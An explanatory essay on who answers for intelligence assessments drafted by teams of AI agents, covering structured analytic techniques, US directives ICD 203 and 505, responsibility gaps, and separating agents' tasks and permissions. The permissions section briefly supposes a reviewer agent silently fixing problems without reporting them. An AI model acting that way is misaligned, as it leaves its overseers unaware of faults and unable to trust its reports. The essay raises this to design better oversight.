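# Accountability When AI Agents Take On Roles in Structured Analytic Teams

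## Structured analysis and the roles given to AI agents

Structured analysis is a way of answering a hard question in set steps, writing down the reasoning at each step so that other people can test it. Intelligence services use it for questions such as whether a government is building a weapon, where the evidence is incomplete and an adversary may have planted some of it. The procedures are called structured analytic techniques. In a typical team, one analyst breaks the question into parts, others gather evidence and weigh rival explanations, a colleague challenges the draft, and a senior analyst signs the result.

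AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over several steps using tools such as search, now do some of that work, but a person still signs the assessment. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a judgement to someone who can impose consequences. If the judgement turns out badly, the person who signed may have to defend reasoning that an agent supplied and evidence it chose, and it is not clear that they can. Intelligence analysis has the most explicit rules on accountability, but any team that issues signed assessments, such as a bank's risk desk, has the same problem.

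### Why intelligence services adopted the techniques

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence had plenty of warning. It had watched the troops gather but took the movements for an exercise, because its analysts wrongly believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft able to strike Israel's airfields. American analysts also thought war unlikely. In response, US officials attempted a formal devil's advocacy programme, which *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes as largely unknown today.

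In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Analysts had started from the belief that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons, so they took a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. This failure changed the rules for analysis. *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004), an internal CIA review, urged analysts to learn from mistakes together and to use contrarian analysis. In it, the head of the agency's analytic directorate compares the job to assembling a 1,000-piece jigsaw with only 200 of the pieces and no picture on the box.

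Structured techniques existed before 2004, but analysts could choose whether to use them. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), the US intelligence reform act of that year made their use mandatory, and Britain and other Western countries carried out similar reforms. The act also required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, to make someone responsible for the objectivity and tradecraft of finished intelligence. That requirement led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) (McMahon, 2024).

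ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current version of ICD 203 apart from later amendments, contains nine tradecraft standards. Five of them bear on who can answer for a judgement:

- Analysts should describe the quality and credibility of their sources and explain which ones matter most to the main judgements.
- They should express the likelihood of an event in fixed terms and explain what makes them uncertain.
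- They should keep reported information apart from their own assumptions and judgements, and spell out what follows if an assumption proves wrong.
- They should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses.
- They should make the most accurate judgement the information allows, and not avoid a hard one for fear of being wrong.

The fixed terms cover seven probability ranges. "Very unlikely" covers 5 to 20% and "unlikely" covers 20 to 45%, so a forecast of exactly 20% could be given either label. ODNI's *ICD 505*, on artificial intelligence, refers questions of analytic bias back to ICD 203, which suggests that officials expect the existing standards to cover machine-drafted work too.

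To check compliance, ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished products and reports to Congress every year, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, its public summary. But Artner, Girven and Bruce studied these evaluations in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review for the research organisation RAND, and found that the evaluators did not try to score whether the analysis had been right. So in practice, an analyst answered mainly for how a paper handled its sources and argument.

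### Four techniques

Decomposition means breaking a question into smaller ones that somebody can research. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), the Defense Intelligence Agency's handbook for analysts, covers it under "issue development" and starts with the wording of the question. One of its examples of a bad question is "Where is the WMD in Iraq?", because it assumes that the weapons exist. The analyst paraphrases the question, reverses it, widens it, narrows it to its components, looks for outside forces and asks "why" several times. With practice this takes five to ten minutes.

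A good breakdown shows how the probabilities combine. For example, if a crossing can close for several independent reasons, the chance that it closes is one minus the chance that none of them occurs. If the analyst leaves out a reason, the answer will be too low, and nothing in the remaining branches will show the omission. People also make the opposite error, called the unpacking effect, in which they tend to give the parts of an event more total probability than the event as a whole. In earlier experiments that Mandel and colleagues cite, students who separately judged the chance of terrorism by al-Qaeda and by others gave a total 2.4 times their estimate for terrorism overall.

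Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) takes the rival explanations and sets them against the evidence in a matrix. The analyst goes through the evidence one row at a time and rates how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). Items that fit everything equally well can go, because they do not help to tell the hypotheses apart. Then the analyst adds up the negative scores only, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it comes out on top. Take an invented port where traffic has halved:

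| Evidence | New customs checks | Storm-damaged cranes | Dockers' go-slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships wait twice as long at anchor | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Satellite images show every crane working | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| The customs service denies any change of rules | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Night shifts have stopped, day shifts run as usual | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| The union has announced no dispute | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of negative scores | −2 | −3 | −1 |

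The go-slow wins with a score of −1. If nobody had thought of it, its column would be missing and new customs checks would win with −2, but the matrix would look just as complete. Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who developed the technique, guards against this in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. His first step is to have analysts with different perspectives brainstorm the possibilities, because people are poor at thinking of them all and cannot pick an answer they never listed.

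The scoring also has problems. The best evidence for the go-slow, the +2 for the missing night shifts, adds nothing to its score. Mandel and colleagues give a starker example, in which a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 loses to one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, although nearly all the evidence supports the first. They also show how much the result depends on where an analyst draws the line between −1 and −2. Suppose five items count mildly against A and three count more strongly against B. A always scores −5. B scores −6 from an analyst who uses −2 freely, −5 from a more careful one and −3 from one who hardly ever uses it. The first analyst would therefore rank A as more likely, the second would rank them equally and the third would favour B, even though all three agree about the evidence.

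A key assumptions check is simpler. The analysts write down what they have taken for granted and question each item. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper that used this technique to identify four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each assumption, the analysts set out the evidence for and against it and the gaps in that evidence, asked what would follow if it was wrong, and looked for signs that it was no longer true. Of the techniques, this one is the most directly relevant to the Iraq estimate. Its weakness is that analysts must first notice their own assumptions.

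In devil's advocacy, someone tries to counter groupthink by building the best case they can against the team's preferred view. In the academic studies that Artner and colleagues reviewed, this did not reliably make people re-examine their assumptions, and it sometimes left them more confident in what they already believed. One plausible reason is that a group that has sat through a ritual objection feels it has dealt with the objections.

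### How well the techniques work

There is surprisingly little evidence on whether structured analytic techniques work, considering how much intelligence agencies invested in them. When Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and methodologists in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how often its analysts used the techniques or what difference this made. The older studies had mixed results. A military college ran two experiments on structured hypothesis testing, and accuracy improved markedly in one and hardly at all in the other. In an experiment by the research organisation MITRE, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks, but only among people with no intelligence background.

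The RAND team then read a small sample of finished intelligence. Six of 29 CIA assessments explicitly used a technique, as did four of 14 National Intelligence Council products (two only in a box or an appendix) and eight of 20 papers in a mixed CIA and DIA sample. The total was 18 of 63, a decade after the reform act. Some analysts may have used a technique without mentioning it, though the reviewers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, nearly all of which included notes on method.

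Papers that used a structured technique covered a wider range of outcomes, while the others mostly assumed that current trends would continue. This is only modest evidence for the techniques, because it rests on the reviewers' own reading and they did not check which forecasts came true. They also found that few papers of either kind consistently described how reliable their sources were, which is the first of the nine standards in ICD 203.

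The 2018 experiment by Mandel and colleagues did measure accuracy. They randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts to two groups of 25. One group took its scheduled ACH training and then had to use the method, while the other worked however it liked and had the training afterwards. The analysts were mostly junior, with 14 months' experience on average. Each read about a detainee from a fictional region and judged the probability that he belonged to each of four tribes. They knew the size of every tribe (5, 20, 30 and 45% of the population) and how common 12 traits were in each, such as speaking a certain language or being under 40. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate the correct answers from those figures, treating the traits as independent within each tribe. The correct probabilities were 8, 15, 46 and 31%.

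The ACH group's probabilities were off by 0.26 on average and the control group's by 0.21. Random numbers would have been off by 0.33. The gap between the groups was small enough to be due to chance, so the result is better read as no sign of a benefit than as proof of harm. Both groups also showed the unpacking effect. Four probabilities that should have added up to 1 came to 1.54 in the control group and 1.77 in the ACH group.

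ACH did make its users much better at rating which traits were informative (their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 in the control group). But those who rated the traits well gave no better probabilities than those who rated them badly. Participants seem not to have carried the insight from the matrix into their answers, and the rule of adding up only the negatives is a plausible reason.

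Simple arithmetic on the analysts' finished estimates did improve accuracy. The researchers adjusted each analyst's four numbers so that they added up to 1, for example by turning 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 into 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. That cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging across all 50 analysts brought it down to 0.09, and most of the gain from averaging came with the first three. Some of that gain was not specific to the analysts' estimates, since averaging reduced the error of random numbers too. But averaging the analysts' estimates also put the tribes in a better order, which averaging random numbers could not do.

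Defenders of ACH can fairly object that real cases do not come with exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues reply that a method which fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a murky one. That reply seems a little hasty, because everyone in the experiment received the full list of four hypotheses, and ACH is mainly supposed to get analysts to think of more hypotheses.

<!-- Correction to the paragraph above: its third sentence should begin "That seems a little quick, because everyone in the experiment received the full list of four hypotheses". -->

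Other defenders make a case that does not depend on accuracy. Kristian Gustafson, an intelligence scholar at Brunel University writing for Centrum Balticum, argues that the techniques chiefly make reasoning transparent and leave a record that others can review, so a commander can see what an assessment is based on. This is the stronger argument for accountability, because people can only justify reasoning they can reconstruct. But analysts do not always leave such a record. Most of the scenario papers in RAND's mixed sample did not explain how the analysts had arrived at their scenarios.

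### The AI version of the team

An AI team copies this division of labour. The human lead directs the team, approves its product and is accountable for it. An agent called the decomposer breaks the main question into sub-questions, and another, the evidence gatherer, searches for source material on each one. The lead turns the material into a draft judgement, usually with a model doing much of the writing. Before the lead signs the draft, an agent called the adversarial reviewer is instructed to find what is wrong with it.

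There is a good practical case for giving agents these roles. Almost everyone in RAND's interviews reported that many analysts find the techniques too slow, especially for work on a short deadline, and an agent can fill in a large matrix in minutes. But a team that copies a technique also copies its weaknesses. A decomposer can miss a branch just as a brainstorming group can. An evidence gatherer can mistake repetition of one original item by several outlets for confirmation, a problem DIA warns of as circular reporting. A model that scores an ACH matrix still has to decide where −1 ends and −2 begins, and a reviewer can raise objections only because the role requires them. Speed may even make these problems worse, since a technique that takes almost no effort is easy to run as a formality.

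AI agents also add a link to the chain of trust. Martin's *AI and expertise* describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret events for them because they cannot be everywhere. An analyst who uses AI agents delegates in turn, and may see as little of the original evidence as the decision-makers do.

### What the CIA uses and what it plans

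CIA deputy director Michael Ellis gave the clearest public statement of where AI's role in intelligence analysis is going in a speech on 9 April 2026. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The CIA also already uses OSIRIS, a platform that summarises open-source material with language models and gives analysts a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

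Ellis spent the rest of the speech on plans. In the coming years, AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic software are to help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. Within a decade, he said, officers will manage teams of AI agents. He promised that the coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts", which is hard to reconcile with having them help draft key judgements, the conclusions readers act on. The check against tradecraft standards also calls for some caution, because a draft can list its sources, use the right probability term and mention an alternative, and still be wrong.

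The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has since announced a restructuring of its technology and acquisition offices, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). He said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach and would take "smart risks" and "course correct", as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*. Correcting course depends on finding out which step went wrong. That spring, ODNI was still developing a common policy framework and standards, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). In the proposal *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, warns that the agencies risk becoming obsolete without radical change.

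### A border crossing: an invented case

In a hypothetical case, a ministry wants to know whether a border crossing will close within 30 days. The human lead passes the question to the decomposer, which returns sub-questions about security incidents, relations between the two governments and technical faults, but none about labour disputes. The evidence gatherer collects material on each sub-question, and the draft relies on three press reports in which officials promise to keep the crossing open. Two of the reports copy the same news agency item, so the team has two independent sources, not three.

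The finished report contains 60 claims and gives a 20% chance of closure. Suppose that figure combines an 8% chance of a security incident, a 7% chance of a political dispute and a 6% chance of a technical fault, any of which would close the crossing. If the three are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.92 × 0.93 × 0.94, or about 80%, so the chance of closure is about 20%. Adding a fourth branch for strikes, at 15%, would have raised the estimate to 32%.

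The adversarial reviewer criticises only the wording. The lead signs after 30 minutes. On day 12 a strike closes the crossing.

A 20% forecast should come true one time in five, so the closure alone does not show that the estimate was wrong. The missing sub-question and the double-counted source would have been faults even if the crossing had stayed open all month.

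## What accountability requires, and who can bear it

When the crossing closes on day 12, the minister who relied on the 20% forecast will want an explanation. The obvious person to ask is the lead, who signed the forecast. The lead might well reply that the decomposer, the evidence gatherer and the reviewer made the mistakes.

### What it means to answer for a judgement

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) defines accountability in terms of who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules and with what consequences. In the border case, the lead answers to the minister for the estimate and the grounds for it. The ground rules are the ministry's standards for analysis, and the consequences might range from a reprimand to dismissal. If the minister could do nothing about a bad answer, the lead might still explain the estimate as a courtesy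 but would not be accountable for it.

People also use "accountability" to mean several other things. Causal responsibility only means having contributed to a result. The decomposer's omission helped make the estimate too low, as a broken sensor might have. Researchers have formal ways of dividing this responsibility among contributors, but contributing to a result does not create a duty to explain it. Blame is a verdict that someone did wrong, and a lead can give a full account and deserve none. Legal liability is a duty that a court can enforce, such as paying damages, and most poor forecasts never reach a court. Auditability is a property of the system and its records, so a ministry could have a perfect log of everything the agents did and still have nobody who must answer for it.

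More accountability can improve judgement or make it worse. In the research that Tetlock and Mellers review, it sometimes led people to estimate probabilities more accurately and take contrary evidence more seriously. In other experiments it made them defensive, more committed to a failing course or more easily distracted by weak clues. The audience also matters, because a lead who knows that the minister wants to hear that the crossing will stay open has a reason to say so.

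### Process and outcome

People can be held accountable for how they reached a judgement (process accountability) or for whether it came true (outcome accountability). Tetlock and Mellers class the original 2007 version of ICD 203 as mainly process accountability. The official evaluations that RAND studied also focused on process.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011) point out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that a single case can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 100%. The closure of the crossing is still slight evidence that the true chance was 32%, the figure with strikes included, rather than 20%, because a closure is 1.6 times as likely at 32%. That evidence is far too weak to justify condemning anyone.

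A long record, however, can provide strong evidence that forecasts are inaccurate. Suppose the lead had given a 20% chance to each of 50 unrelated closures. About ten should happen. If 20 did, the lead would have a lot to explain, because 20 or more would happen less than once in a thousand times if the forecasts were accurate.

Judging the process fairly is also hard once the result is known. People who know the outcome exaggerate how foreseeable it was, and they tend to rate a decision by its result rather than by the care that went into it. After a strike, leaving strikes out of the analysis looks like an elementary mistake. Whether it was one depends on what the team could have known beforehand, such as whether the customs officers' union had threatened to strike.

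In the same article, Tetlock and Mellers use the term "accountability ping-pong" for what happens when critics judge agencies by one outcome at a time. Critics faulted US agencies for drawing too few connections between pieces of evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for drawing too many over Iraq. An agency blamed for missing an event lowers its threshold for issuing warnings, gets a reputation for false alarms and raises the threshold again. These shifts change the mix of misses and false alarms without making anyone better at telling a real threat from a harmless one. After the strike, the lead could add ten points to every future forecast of closure and would look wiser at the next closure without having learned anything about borders.

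Outcome measures also invite manipulation. The authors' chapter describes how division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. Analysts could similarly raise their accuracy scores by taking on easier questions. Some forecasts also lead people to prevent the predicted event. If the minister had read a warning about strikes and settled the dispute, the crossing would have stayed open and the warning would have looked wrong.

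Process accountability can become a ritual in which analysts put their effort into looking rigorous. The border assessment had a decomposed question, named sources, a numerical probability and an adversarial review, so an evaluator who checked only that each step was done would have passed it.

Some experimental evidence supports using outcomes. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different forms of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Earlier research had suggested that focusing on outcomes tends to make judgement worse, but they found that outcome accountability had long-term benefits. However, a tournament gives people a series of questions whose answers become known, and a ministry that asks once about one crossing has nothing comparable.

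A mixture of accountability for process and for outcomes seems most sensible. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of banks that reward traders for their returns, but only within set limits on risk. A trader who makes "too much money" by breaking the limits can lose the job. The equivalent for an analytic team would be to judge each paper by how the team produced it and each lead by accuracy over many papers. Tetlock and Mellers also suggest that intelligence agencies compare the marks supervisors give analysts for good process with how often those analysts later turn out to be right. If there is no correlation, the agency is rewarding the wrong process.

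The chapter also contains a small model of who carries the risk. The value of an analyst's output is *y = a + e*, where *a* is the analyst's effort and *e* is noise that nobody in the job controls. Pay is a fixed salary *s* plus a bonus at rate *b*, so *w = s + by = s + ba + be*. The bonus therefore rewards effort and exposes the analyst to luck at the same rate, and the noisier the work, the more an analyst will prefer *b* = 0. The employer may want the opposite, since more noise makes it more attractive to shift responsibility for mistakes onto subordinates. For the human lead, *e* includes any agent error that the lead has no practical way to detect. A ministry that adds agents and judges the lead by results has therefore moved some of its own risk onto the lead.

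### An argument about who can answer

The case for holding the lead to account only under certain conditions can be written in four steps:

1. Someone must answer for a judgement that other people will act on.
2. An AI agent cannot, because it has no standing to be sanctioned.
3. A person can answer only for what they had knowledge of and control over.
4. So the lead answers for the judgement only if the lead had both.

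The conclusion follows from the third premise alone. The first two explain why it matters, because if the lead fails the test and the agents cannot take over, either another person has the duty or nobody does.

Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes the delegation that best supports the first premise. A policymaker who cannot observe events firsthand also cannot repeat the analyst's work to check it. But the policymaker can have a person who must explain the work and who stands to lose something if the explanation is poor.

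This may not hold for every document a machine produces. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the CIA report mentioned earlier was written with no human involvement. An agency might treat such reports like radar readings, where someone is accountable for the radar's error rate and for telling users about it, but not for each blip. That would be acceptable for routine summaries with a known error rate. An assessment of whether a government will close its border has no known error rate, so the premise still holds for the judgements that matter most here.

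The second premise is partly wrong, because an AI agent can give explanations. If the minister asked the decomposer why it had left out labour disputes, it would produce an explanation, perhaps a persuasive one, but this would be new text and might not match whatever led to the omission. It is harder to make an agent face consequences. A developer can retrain it and a ministry can withdraw it, but these are repairs rather than penalties, since the agent has no salary, post or professional reputation to lose.

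The minister cannot penalize an agent for this assessment. Training does use penalties that change how a model behaves, but the developer applies them, usually long before the minister has read anything. Corporate fines are a better objection to the premise, because companies feel nothing either and the law still fines them. Legislators could in principle give an agent assets that a court could seize, so the premise is true of present institutions but might not stay true. Even if it does, the lead is not the only candidate to be held accountable. The manager who chose the agents and the company that sold them are others.

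The third premise is too strong. Leads have always signed work they did not see done, and nobody accepts "I didn't read it" as a defence from someone whose job was to read it. Accountability should depend on the knowledge and control that were reasonably within the lead's reach. The two faults in the border case differ in how easily the lead could have found them. The list of sub-questions was short, and a lead who read it with some care could have noticed that it contained nothing about labour. To find that two press reports had copied the same agency item, the lead would have had to open and compare both, but had only 30 minutes for 60 claims, or 30 seconds each.

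Some institutions also require people to answer for failures whether or not they knew about them. Ministers in parliamentary systems have resigned over failures they had no part in. This practice makes sense if the duty to explain is separate from blame. A lead who signs takes on the duty to explain, whatever the lead knew. How much blame or punishment is fair depends on what the lead could have known and changed. The fourth step should therefore say that the lead always owes an account, but that this account is a proper justification only if the lead had a real chance to understand and change the work.

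### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Philosophers and social scientists have described three ways in which responsibility can be lost or assigned to the wrong person. The oldest is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it.

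Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, asking whether their act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse an official who should have known better. Thompson rejected two common alternatives. One places all responsibility on the person at the top, who often neither intended nor controlled the result, and "taking full responsibility" can become a ritual that has few consequences for the leader. The other spreads responsibility over the whole group, which fails to distinguish the official who pushed a bad policy from the one who fought it.

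In the border case, this approach points to people besides the lead. An engineer may have written the decomposer's instructions, a manager may have set the deadline, and someone approved the system for use. The agents contribute to the outcome but cannot be responsible for it, so each step that passes from an analyst to an agent leaves one fewer person who can be held responsible.

A critic could object that Thompson's method still leaves some failures for which nobody is accountable. Every individual may have done a passable job while the combination was bad, so that nobody has done enough wrong to answer for the result. The best reply is to make one person answer for how the team divides its work and who checks what. This is an ordinary management duty, and there is no obvious reason why it should lapse when some team members are AI agents.

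The philosopher Andreas Matthias went further in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, a machine's operator is held responsible for what it does because the operator knows how it behaves and can control it. Matthias argued that this does not hold for machines that learn, because their behaviour comes partly from experience that neither the manufacturer nor the operator chose, and neither can predict it even in principle. Holding them responsible would then be unjust, yet the machine cannot be responsible either. He thought that society could not realistically give up such machines and so would have to face this gap in responsibility.

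Language models fit the description fairly well. Most do not keep learning while they work, but nobody can predict what a decomposer will leave out. However, Matthias was concerned with machines that act directly, while a decomposer produces a list that a person can read before it has any effect, so the lead does not have to predict what it will contain. Where an ordinary reading would expose the fault, as with the missing branch, there is no responsibility gap. A gap arises when checking the output would take about as much work as producing it, which is when a team has most reason to use an agent.

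Others would reply that using an unpredictable machine is itself a choice, and that people can answer for it just as the owner of a dangerous dog answers for keeping the dog without being able to foresee each bite. This is right, but it makes people answerable for the decision to use the machine rather than for each of its errors. The manager who bought the decomposer can be expected to justify using it without testing how often it misses an important branch, but that doesn't enable the manager to explain why it missed this one.

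The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about too much responsibility falling on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that a human operator can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The operator absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, but this protects the technology and the organisation behind it rather than the person at the controls.

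One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, while a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation, and much of the blame fell on them. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that automation had taken over most of the control but not a corresponding share of the responsibility.

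The idea of a crumple zone can excuse too much. The pilots of flight 447 did make serious errors, and a lead could dismiss any criticism by claiming to be a crumple zone. But Elish needs to claim only that operators take more of the blame than their control warrants, not that they are innocent. The lead at the ministry faced no emergency and could have refused to sign, so whether criticism is fair depends largely on who decided that 30 minutes was enough. It is fair if the lead had all afternoon and chose to stop there, but if the ministry expected eight such reports a day, the lead is a crumple zone. The signature looks the same in both cases, which is a good reason to record who set the deadline.

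### How US intelligence rules answer the question

Under ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), US intelligence staff remain "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive from AI. ICD 203 mostly holds analysts accountable for their process, so the word "outcomes" in ICD 505, taken literally, makes them accountable for more when they use AI than when they do not.

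The directive also sets conditions on the technology and gives staff certain powers:

- AI must be auditable for performance and for compliance with the rules. Each agency must audit it periodically, and staff must be able to review and verify the results.
- Agencies must track the provenance of their AI, partly through a central register of models.
- They must keep data traceable from the AI's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable".
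- Staff must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace AI findings "when appropriate".
- Recipients of data that AI produced or substantially influenced should be told so, for instance by a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.

Each agency's chief AI officer must also set up a process for identifying who is accountable when an AI output is inaccurate. This is a sensible response to the problem of many hands, at least if the process names people before something goes wrong.

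However, the directive exempts AI that anyone can use free of charge from all but its risk management provisions, provided that the agency has not modified the AI, uses it on the same terms as the public and obeys other laws and policies. An analyst who asked a free chatbot to break down an unclassified question would be outside the accountability clause. ICD 203 would still apply to the finished paper, but it has no explicit rule on AI.

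*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) aimed to fill that gap. McMahon, a senior US government analyst who was then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed adding three sentences to the objectivity standard in ICD 203. When generative AI informs an analytic judgement, analysts "must rely on their own, independent judgment" in writing the assessment. They must be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence, and they must follow the intelligence community's AI ethics framework and their own agency's policies.

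McMahon argues that the present text is not enough. The first tradecraft standard requires analysts to describe their "methodologies", which could include their use of AI, but they may not know whether AI helped produce the findings they build on. It may also become hard to separate a tool's suggestions from the analyst's own thinking, and McMahon cites studies in which workers let a tool's judgement replace their own. He limits the amendment to judgements so that analysts do not have to vouch for every piece of machine-processed data.

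This limit makes sense for an analyst with one AI tool. It fits a team of agents less well, because a decomposer's work falls between processing data and stating a judgement. In the border case, the lead could easily have met the amendment's requirement for an explanation by saying that officials had promised to keep the crossing open, three press reports agreed, and the main risks came to about 20%. That explanation would have been entirely sincere but would have contained both faults. The requirement for independent judgement has the same weakness, since an agent had chosen the possibilities the lead was judging.

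### Do the rules supply knowledge and control?

McMahon recognizes that a duty to explain needs support. He wants tools to cite the original documents so that analysts can recreate a finding, to mark direct quotations, and to separate facts from descriptions of them. If a surveillance team saw a suspect drive through red lights and the wrong way up a one-way street, the tool should report those details, not just that he drove "evasively". An analyst who sees them can decide whether the suspect was trying to evade surveillance or was just driving badly. These measures would help analysts know what a finding rests on, but they are part of McMahon's wider recommendations and are not in the proposed text of ICD 203.

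ODNI's directive also gives the lead some knowledge. Traceable data would probably have helped the lead find the duplicated news item. But the qualification "practicable" allows systems whose data cannot be traced, and the audits cover only the AI's general performance. An audit could establish that a decomposer misses an important branch in one question out of ten. That would help by telling the lead to be careful, but the lead would still have to find out whether the decomposer had missed a branch in the current question.

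ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) comes closer to the problem. It prompts agencies to consider who the accountable human is, whether that person knows it, and what they need to know to judge the AI's reliability. It also prompts them to consider whether whoever receives a complaint has the authority to modify, limit or stop the use of the AI, and whether putting an accountable human into the process could itself introduce bias. These are the right questions, but the framework is expressly not a checklist, so an agency that leaves them unanswered has not broken it. C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that an ODNI official, asked how the office would verify compliance, pointed to documentation that lawyers, inspectors general and privacy officers could consult. Such documentation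 is more useful to overseers afterwards than to the lead before signing.

Training is another way to supply knowledge, and Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that analysts urgently need it. It should at least make them less easily impressed by AI outputs. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that machine-written assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight and pass on an illusion of understanding. A lead under that illusion would believe that the knowledge condition was met. A later section covers evidence that human reviewers do defer to machines.

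A lead who has the power to reject a finding but no time to replace it has little control. The Cipher Brief notes that an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, for someone to validate the sources and for approval. Managers who bought the tools for speed will be tempted to shorten those steps, even though they give people a chance to understand the work. Writing about digital platforms in general, Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that rewarding speed can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error.

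The rules provide a formal power to say no and part of the information needed to use it, but they are written as if there will be enough time to do so. Under ICD 505, the lead at the border ministry would have been accountable for the forecast, entitled to reject the decomposer's list, and perhaps able to trace three press reports back to two sources, but would still have had only 30 seconds for each claim.

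## How roles are kept separate between agents

A lead with 30 seconds for each claim cannot redo the agents' work. The lead may not need to if no agent approves its own work and each one leaves a result that somebody else can inspect. Accountants deal with a similar problem through separation of duties. In a well-run firm, the clerk who enters a supplier's invoice does not approve the payment, and a third person reconciles the bank statement. A clerk who invents a supplier then needs an accomplice, and someone else has a chance to catch an honest typing error. If money does go missing, the auditors know whose work to check first.

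Role separation applies the same idea to AI agents by keeping tasks, information and permissions apart so that no agent both produces and approves the same work. The analogy is imperfect because two clerks have different interests and blind spots, while two agents may run on the same model and share its errors.

### Tasks, information and permissions

Separating tasks means each agent has one job and hands over a finished result. In the border case, the decomposer's list of sub-questions existed before anyone began searching, so an investigator could establish that the labour branch was missing from the start and that the evidence gatherer had not dropped it. If one agent had broken down the question, searched and drafted in a single run, the omission would have been much harder to trace.

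Separating information means controlling what each agent sees, which makes it possible to trace what could have influenced it. The standard example is an evidence gatherer that does not know which answer the team favours. A gatherer that knows the lead expects the crossing to stay open may look for reassuring statements and return a one-sided set of press reports. If it received only neutral sub-questions, a one-sided set must have some other cause, such as what the press chose to print.

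Separating permissions means limiting what each agent can change. Suppose the gatherer can add files to the evidence folder but cannot edit the draft, and the reviewer can comment on the draft but not rewrite it. Every sentence in the draft then came from the drafting model or the lead. A reviewer with editing rights could fix a problem without reporting it. The lead would then never learn about the problem, and nobody would review the new sentence.

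A team can have one kind of separation without the others. Two agents may have different job titles but little other separation, because they share one conversation and each reads everything the other writes, or because both can change every file.

### A six-role team and a question about Taiwan

Robin Dimyanoglu's *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (2026) describes one of the few public tests of an AI team built around structured analytic techniques. Dimyanoglu, who writes the Predictive Defense blog, built the team as a weekend project. He hoped to get the benefits of the techniques without the time they take, which private companies can rarely spare. The team had six roles:

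- An interviewer chatted with the customer about what they wanted to know and which decisions it would inform, then wrote a main question and a set of sub-questions.
- A collection planner matched the sub-questions to sources in a database that gave each source a trust score. It had to avoid relying too much on any one source.
- A collector retrieved material word for word, without summarising or interpreting it. If it had to fall back on an open internet search, it had to flag the results as unverified.
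- A coordinator chose the analytic techniques that suited the question.
- Analyst agents, one for each technique, generated scenarios, tried to refute them, weighed the evidence and checked assumptions. They could also ask for more material.
- A reporter wrote up the result, with a main judgement that a reader could take in within 30 seconds.

This team's design called for a good deal of role separation. The collector did not analyse, and the planner was supposed to tell it what to look for and where without passing on the intelligence question. Dimyanoglu intended this to avoid confirmation bias.

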